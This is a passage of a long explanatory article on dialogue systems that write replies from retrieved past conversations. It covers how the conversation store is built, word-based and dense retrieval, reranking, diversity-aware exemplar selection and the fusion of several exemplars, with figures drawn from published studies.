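# Generating dialogue replies from similar past conversations, and how many to retrieve

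## What it means to reply with past conversations in view

A dialogue system is a program that holds a conversation with a person, such as a support chatbot or a voice assistant. One way to build one is to search a large archive of earlier conversations for those most similar to the current one, then give them to a neural network as part of its input when it writes the next reply. Researchers call this exemplar-based or retrieval-guided generation. The neural version dates from about 2018 and combines two older designs, programs that write every reply from scratch and programs that only return replies people have already written.

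In a Linux help channel, one user writes that automatic login needs "a dm of some sort", and another asks "what is a dm". A dm, or display manager, is the program that puts up the login screen. In an older exchange from the channel's archive, somebody asked "whats a dm?" and was told "e.g. gdm, kdm, xdm". The actual answer in the newer conversation was "lightdm, gdm, kdm, xdm, slim, etc." Pandey, Contractor and colleagues (2018) printed the two exchanges side by side in *Exemplar Encoder-Decoder for Neural Conversation Generation*. Both come from public chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system, which Lowe, Pow and colleagues (2015) divided into 930,000 two-person conversations of about eight turns each in *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus*.

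The *context* is all the turns before the reply, here the remark about automatic login and the question after it. The *reply* is the next turn. The older exchange is an *exemplar*, a past context together with the reply it got, though some systems keep only the reply. Exemplars come from a *conversation store*, an indexed collection of such pairs. One conversation gives several pairs, because almost any turn can serve as the reply to the turns before it. Lowe and colleagues start from the third turn, so a ten-turn conversation yields eight pairs. The *retriever* scores stored conversations against the context and returns the best matches. The *generator* is the neural network that writes the new reply. The *reference reply* is what the person in a test conversation actually wrote, here the list that starts with lightdm.

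The number of exemplars, *k*, can mean the number the retriever returns, the number the generator trains on, or the number in the generator's input when it writes a reply. Pandey and colleagues retrieved five exemplars for each Ubuntu context and trained on all five, but their system wrote each reply from only one.

### Writing from scratch and reusing old replies

A neural generator produces a reply one word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, given the context and the words it has written so far. It picks a word, adds it to the reply and repeats, until it picks a special marker that means "stop". The probability of a whole reply $T$ to a message $S$ is the product of the steps:

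$$p(T \mid S) = \prod_{i} p(t_i \mid S, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, over many real conversations so that the word a person actually used next becomes more probable. Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, trained one early generator on IT helpdesk chats and another on film subtitles. The helpdesk version could guide a user to a fix for a technical problem and needed very few hand-written rules.

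A generator's most probable reply is often an empty one. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a generator on 20 million pairs of subtitle lines and ranked its candidate replies by average log-probability, where scores closer to zero mean more likely replies. For "How old are you?" the reply "I don't know." scored −0.79 and "Twenty-five." scored −1.64. The probability of replying with an age is divided among many possible ages, while "I don't know" fits after nearly every question and always uses the same words.

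Li and colleagues got more varied replies by ranking on $\log p(T \mid S) - \lambda \log p(T)$ instead, which marks down a reply that would be likely whatever the question. But a new ranking can only reorder what the network is already able to produce. If the names gdm and kdm have left no usable trace in the weights, no value of $\lambda$ will bring them up. This is roughly the case that Pandey and colleagues make for exemplars: a plain generator has to carry everything it will ever need in its weights. For five Ubuntu contexts they print the replies of two generators that work without exemplars, and five of those ten replies are some version of not knowing how to do it. (They chose the five contexts to show off their own system, so the proportion means little.)

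This blandness was mostly a problem with the networks of that period. Lee, Lee and Gan (2025), in *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs*, assume that modern large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose text generators behind today's chatbots, can mostly write fluent and engaging replies. These models still lack local knowledge, such as how a particular help desk handles a particular error.

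A retrieval-only chatbot has no generator at all. Ji, Lu and Li (2014), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Short Text Conversation*, built one from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, using posts and the comments that people had left under them. Given a new message $q$, a fast search first cuts the store down to a manageable set of post-comment pairs $(p, r)$. Slower matching models then judge each pair on several features $\Phi_i$, and the system adds these up with weights $\omega_i$:

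$$\text{score}(q, (p, r)) = \sum_i \omega_i \, \Phi_i(q, (p, r))$$

It returns the comment with the highest score, word for word. The top comment was suitable for 64% of test messages.

Every such reply was written by a person, so it reads naturally and can be vivid, but it was meant for someone else. *Retrieve and Refine* (Weston, Dinan and Miller, 2018) includes a conversation in which one speaker introduces himself as George, and the other says she is Regina and asks whether he enjoys dance. Answering as George, the retrieval system returned "hello george my name is pink", which greets George instead of Regina and gives the wrong name for the speaker.

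Weston and colleagues also had people chat with both kinds of system and rate them out of 5. The retrieval system scored higher than the plain generator on engagement, 3.66 against 2.70. It scored lower on consistency, 3.61 against 3.90, though with about a hundred conversations per system that gap could be noise. A guessing task gave firmer evidence that the retrieval system's replies fit less well. Each system was given a short invented biography to stick to, and people could tell the right biography from a random one 90% of the time for the generator but only 73% for the retrieval system. The generator's weakness shows in how seldom it used rare words, which made up 0.4% of its output, against 3.0% for people and 4.0% for the retrieval system.

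### What an exemplar supplies and what it leaves out

In the dm case, the exemplar first supplies content, three correct names that the generator might not have produced unaided. It also supplies wording (a bare list after "e.g.") and tone (the shorthand of a busy volunteer). Read literally, the question is a request for a definition, but neither the old answer nor the new one gives one. A few examples are an acceptable answer in this channel, and the generator picks up that custom from the exemplar.

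The old reply does not mention lightdm or slim, so any generator that adds them must get them from its weights. The reply also comes from a conversation about a program restarting, so it does not address this user's question about automatic login. A really good answer would name a display manager that handles automatic login well.

Another pair from Pandey and colleagues shows a worse gap. A helper asks a user which version of Ubuntu he has. The retriever finds an old conversation with the same question, where the reply was "I'm using ubuntu server 10.04 64". The user's real answer was also 10.04, but only by luck. If he had been running another version, the retrieved number would have been wrong, and nothing in either text would have revealed the error.

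Some stored replies also depend on information that neither speaker wrote down. For example, Ji and colleagues found a Weibo post about watching the sunset in Hawaii where a commenter asked when the talk would be. The commenter knew that the trip was for a conference, but the same question would be baffling under a stranger's holiday post.

Barezi, Kabuo and Nerella (2026), in *Before the Ticket*, built an assistant for Purdue University's computing help desk and found that many past staff replies report an action, such as "I've added you to the standby queue". An assistant that copies that sentence tells the user something untrue, because it can't add anyone to a queue. The researchers had an LLM rewrite such replies as instructions for requesting the change, then deleted 632 replies that still claimed an action or described a temporary condition such as an outage.

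### Why one context has many good replies

In Ji and colleagues' example, the Hawaii post drew seven comments, all of them fitting replies. One told the traveller to enjoy it and share photos, another asked to come along next time, a third asked how long the stay would be, and a fourth told him to stop showing off while the rest of the lab was still coding. Lee and colleagues give a more constrained example. A couple learn that the airline is offering a discount on a honeymoon package, but the sentence breaks off before the destination. The partner might reply "The Maldives?" or "Hawaii!" or name Japan, Fiji or Bali.

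A context $c$ can have many acceptable replies, which researchers call the one-to-many problem. These replies follow a distribution $p(r \mid c)$, and a recorded conversation usually gives a single draw from it. This is true even in technical support, where Lowe and colleagues note that several people would often answer the same opening question differently. They stored each answer as a separate conversation.

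Training suffers because it treats the one recorded reply as the only right one. The survey *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (2023) points out that an objective with a single true next word cannot capture the variety of real conversation, and it links bland replies to this. Such training can also make a good exemplar unhelpful. Suppose the retriever had found an old answer to "what is a dm" that read "the program that draws your login screen". This is a good reply, but the reference reply is a list of names, and the definition does not make those names more probable. *Understanding and Improving the Exemplar-based Generation for Open-domain Conversation* (2021) describes how, when this happens repeatedly, the generator learns to ignore the exemplar and write from the context alone.

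Evaluation has the same problem. A generated reply that defines a display manager shares no words with the list in the reference reply, so a measure of shared wording such as BLEU gives it no credit, though a human rater might well prefer it. Barezi and colleagues warn that all three of their automatic comparisons with the recorded answer give too little credit to a correct answer that differs from it. One remedy is a grading rule that allows for such differences. *SkillForge* (2026), on AI agents for cloud technical support, has an LLM compare each reply with the human agent's and accept a different solution if it agrees with how the ticket was finally resolved. But a reply fails if the human agent asked for a screenshot or a domain name and the system offered a generic fix without asking.

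Better language models have not solved the problem. Lee and colleagues observe that most LLM-based dialogue agents do not explicitly address it. They propose generating five different replies and choosing one with a model of human preference. *Real-Time Short-Response Selection for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), which describes a speech system that picks short replies from a pool, lists the problem as an open limitation and gives "What do you think?" as its example.

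### Documents, and the user's own past

Many current chatbots retrieve documents rather than conversations, a method usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) describes "dialogue retrieval" and "knowledge retrieval" as two variants of the same step, in which a search result is added to the generator's input. A reply that draws on a document, such as a manual page on display managers, should be faithful to the facts in it, whereas the generator may imitate, adapt or ignore an exemplar, which is one person's answer to another.

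The distinction is not always clear in practice, since a resolved support ticket is a conversation that also contains a fix. Barezi and colleagues describe Purdue's manuals and support tickets as holding different kinds of knowledge. The manuals are authoritative and current, but they describe the system as designed and don't cover the unusual error a user is seeing. The tickets record what worked last time, but they go out of date and contain other people's data.

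Recalling the same user's earlier sessions is another task. In 2023 Takasaki, Yoshinaga and Toyoda, in *Effective Dialogue-Context Retriever for Long-Term Open-Domain Conversation*, worked with pairs of Twitter users who had on average about 15 earlier conversations with each other, and searched only those. They write that systems like that of Pandey and colleagues use logs from many speakers and produce replies that suit no user in particular, whereas theirs fits the reply to one person. If the user asking about dms had mentioned last month that he runs the KDE desktop, a system that retrieved that session would have reason to suggest kdm, while one that searched only strangers' conversations would lack that information. The search methods still overlap a good deal. One variant that Takasaki and colleagues tested passes on only the utterance that followed the matching passage, an idea they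 credit to Pandey and colleagues.

### Where people use it now

Support desks are an obvious place to use this technique because the same questions keep coming back. Barezi and colleagues at Purdue tested its simplest modern form. They searched past support tickets for the five problems most similar to the new question, then put those problems and their resolutions in an LLM's prompt. They used 400 questions to compare this method with fine-tuning, which meant further training a small LLM on the same set of tickets.

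Fine-tuning scored higher than retrieval for correctness, with an average of 3.20 out of 5 from two LLM judges, against 2.86. Retrieval did no better than the small model without either method. One judge's scores showed no real difference between fine-tuning and retrieval, so the margin depends on the judge. Retrieval produced more complete answers, partly because they were longer, but more of their steps did not apply to the case. Retrieval is easier to update, because new tickets only need indexing, while the fine-tuned model needs retraining. The researchers used the fine-tuned model in the assistant they built.

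In emotional support, the exemplar's tone matters more than its facts. *Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 146 studies from 2020 to May 2024, found that the field was moving from purpose-built networks to general LLMs, which brought more flexible language but also concerns about reliability and safety. *ESCRAG-R1* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses exemplars to steer such a model. The model drafts a reply, the retriever uses the draft to find three counselling exemplars, and the model rewrites the draft using them. In one of the paper's examples, a client asks whether to keep seeing friends whose jokes hurt. The draft turned quickly to setting boundaries. The counsellors in the retrieved exemplars acknowledged the hurt and held back from advice, and the rewritten reply did the same.

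LLMs wrote the exemplars there in simulated sessions, so they are not records of real counselling. The exemplars also help less when the model has not been trained to use them. When Liu and colleagues added three exemplars to the input of a small untuned model, its score for empathy without lecturing rose from 7.20 to 8.16 out of 10, but its score for a coherent counselling strategy fell from 7.97 to 7.18. Another LLM gave the scores. Liu and colleagues intend the system for research only and warn against using it in place of a counsellor.

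## Building the conversation store and finding similar conversations

The help-desk test at Purdue and the counselling system both began with a search, and a generator can't use a conversation that the search doesn't return. Before anyone uses the system, a developer decides what counts as one entry in the conversation store and which part of an entry to compare with the new conversation. Much of what the search returns depends on these choices.

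### Cutting up and cleaning the old conversations

One conversation can yield several context-reply pairs. Penha and Hauff (2023), in *Do the Findings of Document and Passage Retrieval Generalize*, used 246,000 pairs from 35,500 conversations on a Microsoft help forum, about seven per conversation. Not every pair belongs in the store. Pandey and colleagues used the Ubuntu logs and 127,466 chats between employees and a technical support desk. In the support desk chats, they modelled only the agent's replies, but the Ubuntu logs do not mark who is helping whom. When an Ubuntu user asked about closing ports in a firewall, the reply from one similar past conversation was "how do i block all ports with ufw?", a question from someone who also needed help, which a support bot could not use.

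The alternative is to store whole conversations. A fix may emerge only after six turns of questions, and a stored reply like "yes, that one" makes little sense without them. But a long conversation can cover several topics, so it matches many queries weakly and none well. For document search, *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) got better results from fixed blocks of 100 words than from natural paragraphs. For dialogue, *Retrieval-based Goal-Oriented Dialogue Generation* (Gonzalez, Augenstein and Søgaard, 2019) limited contexts to three turns because that worked best in early trials. A store can also match on the short pair and link it to the full conversation in case the generator needs more context.

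Duplicates matter more here than in an ordinary search engine because k, the number of conversations retrieved, is small. If the store holds forty copies of one exchange, a search for five examples may return the same text five times. Exact copies are easy to remove, but removing near copies requires a similarity threshold, and a loose threshold will also delete answers that differ in one important detail.

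Bad replies are harder to define. They include false claims of action, which the Purdue team's filter targets, and replies such as "no idea". A rule against short replies would catch many of these, but it would also delete "lightdm", which may be all the user wanted. This is also the stage for removing personal data and for keeping test conversations out of the store.

A developer can store a good reply with placeholders for the details that won't apply to a new conversation. Gonzalez and colleagues replaced phone numbers, booking references and train IDs this way, mainly to keep the vocabulary small, but left in other details such as times and prices. One of their generated replies gave a journey time of 79 minutes instead of the correct 88. The wrong number may have come from the exemplar or from the generator's weights, but either way a placeholder filled from a live timetable would have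 been safer.

### Choosing what to compare

A retriever can compare the new context with old contexts or directly with old replies. Comparing contexts assumes that a reply to a similar past context will also suit the new one. This works well in the display-manager example, where "what is a dm" and "whats a dm?" are almost the same question. The old reply, "e.g. gdm, kdm, xdm", shares no words with the new question, so searching replies by shared words would miss it.

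Matching contexts can retrieve an old question that fits perfectly but has a useless answer. A retriever that scores the replies themselves can skip a bad one, but it needs training on which replies go with which contexts, since this is often impossible to tell from the wording alone.

The query can be the last turn or the whole history. The conversation in which a helper asks for the user's Ubuntu version began with a question about upgrading PHP. The last turn shows that the reply should be a version number, but only the earlier turn mentions PHP. Long histories contain many words that have little to do with the next reply. In the three collections that Penha and Hauff used, contexts averaged between 77 and 474 words and replies between 11 and 71. Pandey and colleagues searched on the whole context but gave the last turn double weight.

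Penha and Hauff had a language model guess, for each stored reply, what context might have led to it, then added the guesses to the reply before indexing so that a word-based search could match them. They measured how often the top ten results included the reply a person had actually given. On conversations from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, guessing only the last turn gave 32.5%, against 30.9% for guessing the whole context. Guessing only the last turn also did better on Ubuntu chats (7.6% against 6.7%), but slightly worse on the Microsoft forum (20.2% against 20.8%). The last turn therefore probably contains most of the useful information, though the differences are small.

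Adding words to the query made retrieval worse. A standard technique called RM3 adds words from the first results to the query and searches again. It cut the top-ten figure on all three collections, from 29.9% to 20.6% on Stack Exchange. One of the researchers looked at 60 expanded contexts and found that only 18% had gained at least one relevant word. Expansion often helps web searches, which are only a few words long, but a dialogue context is usually detailed already.

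### Scoring by shared words

The standard word-based method is BM25, whose theory Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, set out. It relies on an inverted index, which lists for each word the entries that contain it, so the retriever only has to score entries that share a word with the query. For a query $Q$ with words $q_i$ and a stored text $D$, the score is

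$$\text{BM25}(Q, D) = \sum_i \text{IDF}(q_i)\,\frac{f(q_i, D)\,(k_1 + 1)}{f(q_i, D) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

$$\text{IDF}(q_i) = \ln\frac{N + 1}{n(q_i) + 0.5}$$

Here $f(q_i, D)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the stored text, $|D|$ is the length of that text in words, and avgdl is the average length in the store. $N$ is the number of entries, and $n(q_i)$ is the number that contain the word. The IDF term gives rare words a high weight. The constant $k_1$ (unrelated to k, the number of exemplars) limits the gain from repeating a word, and $b$ sets the penalty for long texts. *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025) gives typical values of 1.5 for $k_1$ and 0.75 for $b$.

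As an example, we can score two stored contexts from Pandey and colleagues' examples against the query "what is a dm". In the first, which has 13 words, someone says "if you're running a dm, it will probably restart x", and someone else asks "whats a dm?" The second is the 29-word conversation about upgrading a program, which ends "what version of ubuntu do you have?" We assume that the store has 500,000 entries averaging 21 words, and that the query words have the frequencies assumed in the table.

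| Query word | Entries with the word (assumed) | IDF | Score, "whats a dm?" context | Score, upgrade context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| what | 100,000 | 1.61 | 0 | 1.37 |
| is | 250,000 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 300,000 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0 |
| dm | 500 | 6.91 | 11.24 | 0 |
| Total | | | 12.1 | 1.4 |

The right context scores much higher, almost entirely because it contains the rare word "dm". The second "dm" adds less than the first. One occurrence would multiply the IDF by 1.21, two multiply it by 1.63, and no number of repetitions could raise the factor above 2.5. The upgrade context scores only for "what", which the better match misses because it has "whats", and BM25 treats the two as different words unless the developer normalises them first. More seriously, an old conversation that began "which program shows the login screen?" would score zero because it shares no words with the query.

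### Scoring by meaning

Dense retrieval addresses that gap by turning each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Karpukhin and colleagues used two copies of BERT, a language model that reads text and does not generate it. One encoder, $E_Q$, handles queries and the other, $E_P$, handles stored passages, and each produces 768 numbers. The score is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results:

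$$s(q, p) = E_Q(q)^{\top} E_P(p)$$

Because neither encoder needs the other's text, the developer can compute every stored vector in advance. With one 768-number vector per pair, 500,000 pairs take about 1.5 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. When a query arrives, the system encodes it once and looks for the stored vectors that have the highest dot products with the query vector.

Training needs examples of right and wrong matches. For dialogue, the query is a context $c$, the right match is the reply that followed, $r^+$, and the wrong ones, $r_j^-$, are replies from elsewhere. Training then minimises

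$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(c, r^+)}}{e^{s(c, r^+)} + \sum_j e^{s(c, r_j^-)}}$$

which pushes the score of the real reply up and the scores of the others down. The cheapest source of wrong replies is the training batch itself. In a batch of 128 contexts, each one can use the other 127 replies as its wrong answers, at almost no extra cost. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), a survey, traces this trick to work on choosing replies for Smart Reply, Google's feature for suggesting short answers to emails.

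Karpukhin and colleagues' dense retriever found a passage containing the answer among its top 20 results for 78.4% of questions that people had typed into Google, compared with 59.1% for BM25. BM25 did better on SQuAD, a dataset for which people wrote each question while looking at the passage and so tended to reuse its words. A weighted sum of the two methods' scores beat either method alone on SQuAD, but did slightly worse than dense retrieval alone on the Google questions.

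Those were factual questions over Wikipedia. For dialogue, Penha and Hauff's comparison is again the most useful. The table gives the percentage of test contexts for which the real reply ranked in the top ten of all replies in the collection.

| Retriever | Stack Exchange | Microsoft forum | Ubuntu chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 29.9 | 17.7 | 7.0 |
| Dense, trained on web searches only | 14.3 | 15.7 | 5.0 |
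| Dense, trained on 1.17 billion varied text pairs | 34.1 | 33.9 | 9.7 |
| The same, then trained on the collection with random wrong replies | 30.7 | 38.7 | 12.8 |
| The same, with the most tempting wrong replies | 14.6 | 30.6 | 5.1 |
| The same, with slightly less tempting ones | 31.6 | 39.7 | 10.7 |

BM25 beat a dense retriever trained only on web searches, but a broadly trained dense retriever beat BM25 on all three collections, so the training data mattered more than the method. Training the broadly trained retriever further on the collection itself helped on two of the three. Penha and Hauff suspect that it didn't help on Stack Exchange because the broad training data already included that site.

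The collapse in the fifth row comes from the one-to-many problem. Many search systems improve when they train on wrong answers that look almost right, but in conversation those replies are often good ones. In one Ubuntu chat, a user thought a new release, Dapper, was coming out that night, and the actual reply was "just kidding couple hours". The retriever had picked another reply, about a possible delay to Dapper, as a wrong answer. Training against it would teach the encoders to separate a context from a good reply. Penha and Hauff recovered most of the loss with a crude fix, using the replies ranked 91st to 100th as wrong examples instead of the top ten.

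The percentages probably understate how well all these retrievers would work as sources of exemplars. The test counts only one reply as correct, and in real use that reply isn't in the store. An exemplar only has to be something the generator can use.

### A retriever trained on empathetic conversations

Majumder, Gelbukh and colleagues (2021), in *Exemplars-guided Empathetic Response Generation Controlled by the Elements of Human Communication*, asked whether training a retriever of this kind on conversations gave better exemplars. Their system, LEMPEx, uses EmpatheticDialogues, a set of 24,850 two-person conversations in which one speaker describes an emotional experience. Each conversation is labeled with one of 32 emotions. The exemplars are replies alone, and the retriever matches the context directly to them.

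LEMPEx's retriever is Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever, trained further with the real reply as the right answer and random replies from other conversations as wrong ones. According to the paper's text, the wrong replies came from conversations with a different emotion, though its pseudocode also draws them from conversations with the same emotion. Excluding the same emotion makes sense as a guard against false negatives, since "I'm so sorry to hear that" would suit hundreds of sad stories. But LEMPEx searches for exemplars only within the same emotion, so this exclusion would leave the retriever with little training on the distinctions it has to make. A live system would also have to identify the user's emotion before applying this filter.

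Majumder and colleagues then compared the two retrievers on 100 randomly chosen cases and judged the trained one's exemplars better in 92. For a user who had set a personal record at the gym, the original retriever returned "Ohh nice!" The trained one returned "Whoa, that is really impressive! How much do you bench now?", which, unlike the first reply, gives a generator something specific to use.

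Three people rated replies to 100 test contexts from 1 to 5 to test whether exemplars improved the generated replies. The plain generator scored 3.34 for empathy, and the version with exemplars scored 3.55. Relevance rose from 3.36 to 3.69 and fluency from 4.42 to 4.65. Adding training objectives that rewarded empathy raised the empathy score to 3.76, still far below the 4.48 for replies written by people. The version with exemplars had 165 million weights and the plain one had 28 million, so some of the gain may come from size. The paper has no test that separates the effect of size from the effect of exemplars.

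The retriever had trouble with longer conversations. Majumder and colleagues and their raters noticed that it often returned the same replies as for the opening turn, even after the conversation had moved on. The researchers also credit the extra training with better matches in multi-turn contexts, so the retriever may have improved on the original and still been poor. This would be a serious fault for a help desk, where the user's second message often changes the problem.

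### Reranking a short list

Encoding the two texts separately makes the search fast, but the retriever never compares them word by word. A cross-encoder reads the context and a candidate together and gives the pair a single score. *RocketQA* (2020), on document search, describes cross-encoders as more capable than separate encoders but less efficient. Running one over half a million entries for every message would be far too slow, so systems usually run a fast search for a short list and then reorder it with a slower model, which can't recover a good exemplar that the search missed.

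Gonzalez and colleagues built an early example in dialogue, Exemplar-HRED, in 2019. It answers customers who want to book trains, hotels and restaurants, using MultiWOZ, a set of 10,438 such conversations. For each user message, it retrieves the ten most similar past user messages (k = 10). To save time, the search is approximate, so it may return a message slightly further away than the true nearest one, within a set margin. A small neural network then reorders the ten using several measures of text similarity, and the system uses only the reply to the top one when writing its own (k = 1).

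Seven people compared 100 replies from this system with replies from the same generator without exemplars. They found the exemplar version more appropriate 59% of the time and the plain version 14%, and answered "both" or "neither" for the rest. BLEU, which measures overlap with reference replies, rose only from 23.6 to 24.1. The largest gain came from staying on the subject, since the plain generator often talked about trains to someone booking a hotel. The share of correct details that the system supplied, such as a restaurant's area, rose from 60.4% to 77.6%.

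An exemplar can keep a reply on topic but still lead to the wrong outcome. In one test conversation, the human agent said they could not make the booking, but Exemplar-HRED generated "certainly!" and a reference number. A reranker that uses only the similarity of user messages cannot detect this problem, because two customers can make the same request on days when different tables are free. Gonzalez and colleagues did not report results without the reranker, so how much it contributed to the improvement is unknown. Other systems rerank on more than wording, and Majumder and colleagues mention one from 2020 that also matches on topic.

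### Keeping the second exemplar from repeating the first

Ranking by similarity alone tends to fill the list with versions of the same reply. In one LEMPEx example, a user's father had phoned crying for help, and the five exemplars included "Why what happened?", "How come?", "What is the matter?" and "Oh no, why is that?" The last three add almost nothing to the first, and none of the four offers comfort.

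Diversity-aware selection picks exemplars one at a time and marks down candidates that resemble those already on the list. The best-known rule, maximal marginal relevance, chooses the candidate $d$ with the highest value of

$$\lambda\, s(c, d) - (1 - \lambda) \max_{d' \in S} s(d, d')$$

where $S$ is the set chosen so far and $\lambda$ sets the balance between relevance and variety. Suppose "Why what happened?" is already in. "What is the matter?" has a relevance of 0.88 and a similarity of 0.95 to the first choice, while "I hope he's all right" has a relevance of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.40. With $\lambda$ at 0.7 the first gets 0.33 and the second 0.44, so the comforting reply takes the place. A low $\lambda$ can backfire by bringing in exemplars whose only merit is that they are different. For a system that writes from a single exemplar, as Exemplar-HRED does, none of this matters.

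A simpler method is to choose examples by label. *How to Retrieve Examples in In-context Learning to Improve Conversational Emotion Recognition* (2025) takes the stored utterance closest to the new one, then adds three arbitrary examples, one for each remaining emotion. The task is to name the speaker's emotion, so it clearly helps to show the LLM one example of each possible answer. Reply writing has no fixed list of answers, although examples from a counselling store could cover different types of response, such as a question and a reassurance.

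### Choosing exemplars for particular people and prompts

Much of the recent work keeps the basic dense search and changes the text that goes into it. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRCCF*, assume that two people with the same problem may need different kinds of support. They use ESConv, a set of 1,300 emotional support conversations with about 30 turns each. Each entry in their store has four parts: what the client said, the supporter's reply, a label for the support strategy behind that reply, and a short description of the client, which another model extracts from the conversation. The query joins the current client's description to the last message, so the description in effect replaces the long history.

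The retriever looks only at entries about the same type of problem, and ranks them by a weighted sum of two similarities:

$$\text{score}(i) = \alpha\, s(\text{query}, \text{entry}_i) + \beta\, s(\text{client}, \text{client}_i)$$

The first term compares the query with the stored description, strategy and reply, and the second compares the two client descriptions. The generator, a small model from before the LLM era, gets the five best pairs, cut off at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). Using five pairs gave the best results on automatic measures among the settings Luo and colleagues tried.

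Removing retrieval from PRCCF cut its BLEU-2 score, which counts shared words and word pairs, from 10.71 to 6.95. Removing only the comparison of clients cut it to 9.96. The first drop probably overstates what the exemplars contribute, because PRCCF seems unusually weak without its retriever. CauESC, an earlier system that concentrates on the causes of a client's emotions, scored 8.17 on the same data. The second, much smaller drop is more believable. Crowd workers preferred PRCCF in 57% of cases and D²RCU, which retrieves by meaning alone, in 37%. But PRCCF also filters background knowledge, so the human test doesn't isolate the effect of the client descriptions.

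With LLMs, the exemplars go into the prompt, and retrieval often relies on a ready-made encoder. Two studies of related tasks include the conversation history in the query. *In-Context Examples Matter* (2025), on recognising emotions, joins the current utterance to its context and searches with an existing model, excluding anything from the same conversation. *Factors affecting the in-context learning abilities of LLMs for dialogue state tracking* (2025) covers recording what a user has asked for, such as a cheap hotel for Tuesday. It compares a general multilingual encoder with one trained to place turns close together when they play the same role in a conversation, such as making a request. Matching turns by their role might suit reply writing well, since a generator often needs to know what kind of turn comes next, but neither study tested generated replies.

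*Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) generates a prediction of what one particular person will say next, for example a Supreme Court justice questioning a lawyer. It retrieves that person's past turns in similar contexts, and an LLM then writes a possible reason for each one. Reasons can be too loose if the LLM is just shown the context and the turn and asked for an explanation. "I was feeling thirsty" fits an order of orange juice, but it fits water just as well. *Recon* therefore generates four reasons for each turn, hides the real turn, has a model predict it from each reason, and keeps the reason that gives the closest prediction.

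Every method in the test used the same retrieved examples, so any difference came from the added reasons. An LLM judge preferred the predictions made with selected reasons 54.7% of the time, leaving out ties, and a judge from another company's model family preferred them 52.1% of the time. Two people who did not know which method had made each prediction preferred them an average of 60.7% of the time on 100 pairs.

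## Combining several exemplars into one reply

The retriever returns a ranked list of past replies, and the generator has to write one new reply from it. Fusion combines these exemplars with the context and sets how much influence each one has. The fusion method therefore determines whether increasing k adds information or mainly takes influence away from the best exemplar.

The simplest method is to keep one exemplar and discard the rest, as Exemplar-HRED does with its ten candidates. Retrieving twenty would give its reranker more options without lengthening the generator's input, and a bad candidate would do no harm unless the reranker picked it. But the reply can never draw on two exemplars. If one old answer to "what is a dm" lists gdm and kdm and another recommends lightdm, the generator receives only one of them.

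### Weighting exemplars by similarity

The Exemplar Encoder-Decoder, which Pandey and colleagues published in 2018, trains on several exemplars and weights each one by how closely its context matches the current one. Its encoders are recurrent networks, which read text in order and condense it into a vector. One network reads each turn of the context word by word, and another reads the resulting turn vectors to produce a single vector $c_e$ for the whole context. A separate network turns the reply of exemplar $i$ into a vector $r_e^{(i)}$. The system then joins the two end to end:

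$$e_i = [c_e;\, r_e^{(i)}]$$

The exemplar's own context is not part of $e_i$. It only determines the exemplar's weight, through the dot product of its vector $c_e^{(i)}$ with the vector of the current context:

$$s_i = \frac{\exp(c_e^{\top} c_e^{(i)})}{\sum_{l=1}^{k} \exp(c_e^{\top} c_e^{(l)})}$$

This formula, the softmax, turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Two exemplars with dot products of 2.0 and 0.6 get weights of 0.80 and 0.20. Because the total is fixed, each extra exemplar reduces the weights of the others. If nine exemplars score 0.6 instead of one, the best exemplar's weight falls from 0.80 to 0.31, although it matches the context as well as before.

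For each reference reply $r$, training then maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i \log p(r \mid e_i)$$

The generator computes the probability of the reference reply given each exemplar separately, and the weights set how much each result counts. Training also adjusts the encoders that produce the weights, so an exemplar should gain weight if its reply helps predict the reference reply. The generator never receives two exemplars together, so it doesn't learn to merge them.

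Training used five exemplars per context for Ubuntu and three for the technical support chats, but the system writes each reply from only the exemplar with the highest learned weight. The extra exemplars gave the generator more training in using old replies, but Pandey and colleagues did not report results for other numbers of exemplars.

The Ubuntu scores measure how well each reply matches the reference reply in two kinds of content: activities, from a list of 192 verbs, and entities, from a list of 3,115 technical names. F1 combines the share of the system's items that also appear in the reference with the share of the reference's items that the system produced, and a perfect score is 100.

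| System | Activity F1 | Entity F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent generator (LSTM) | 1.18 | 0.87 |
| Generator that reads turn by turn (HRED) | 4.34 | 2.22 |
| The same with a random element for variety (VHRED) | 4.63 | 2.53 |
| Retrieval alone | 4.23 | 2.72 |
| Exemplar Encoder-Decoder | 4.87 | 2.99 |

The Exemplar Encoder-Decoder scored highest on both measures, but by small margins. Retrieval alone beat every plain generator on technical names, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the old replies. On activities, the model improved on VHRED by finding more of the reference's verbs, since precision was almost the same (6.42 against 6.43). All the scores are low, partly because of the one-to-many problem.

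Pandey and colleagues report no human ratings, which matters because the system could use the right words and still write nonsense. When one user couldn't uninstall a package, the exemplar was a command for forcing its removal. The system wrote "sudo dpkg reconfigure package package manager", which names the right tool but would not remove anything.

### Where the logarithm goes

In their conference slides, Pandey and colleagues give a different objective from the one in the paper:

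$$\log \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\, p(r \mid e_i)$$

Pandey and colleagues derive their training objective by treating the choice of exemplar as unknown and summing the reply's probability over the candidates. This derivation gives the log of an average, but the objective stated in the paper is an average of logs. They do not explain the difference, so it is unclear which objective produced the published scores.

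The two treat poor exemplars very differently. Suppose a good exemplar has weight 0.8 and gives the reference reply a probability of 0.01, while a poor one has weight 0.2 and gives it 0.0001:

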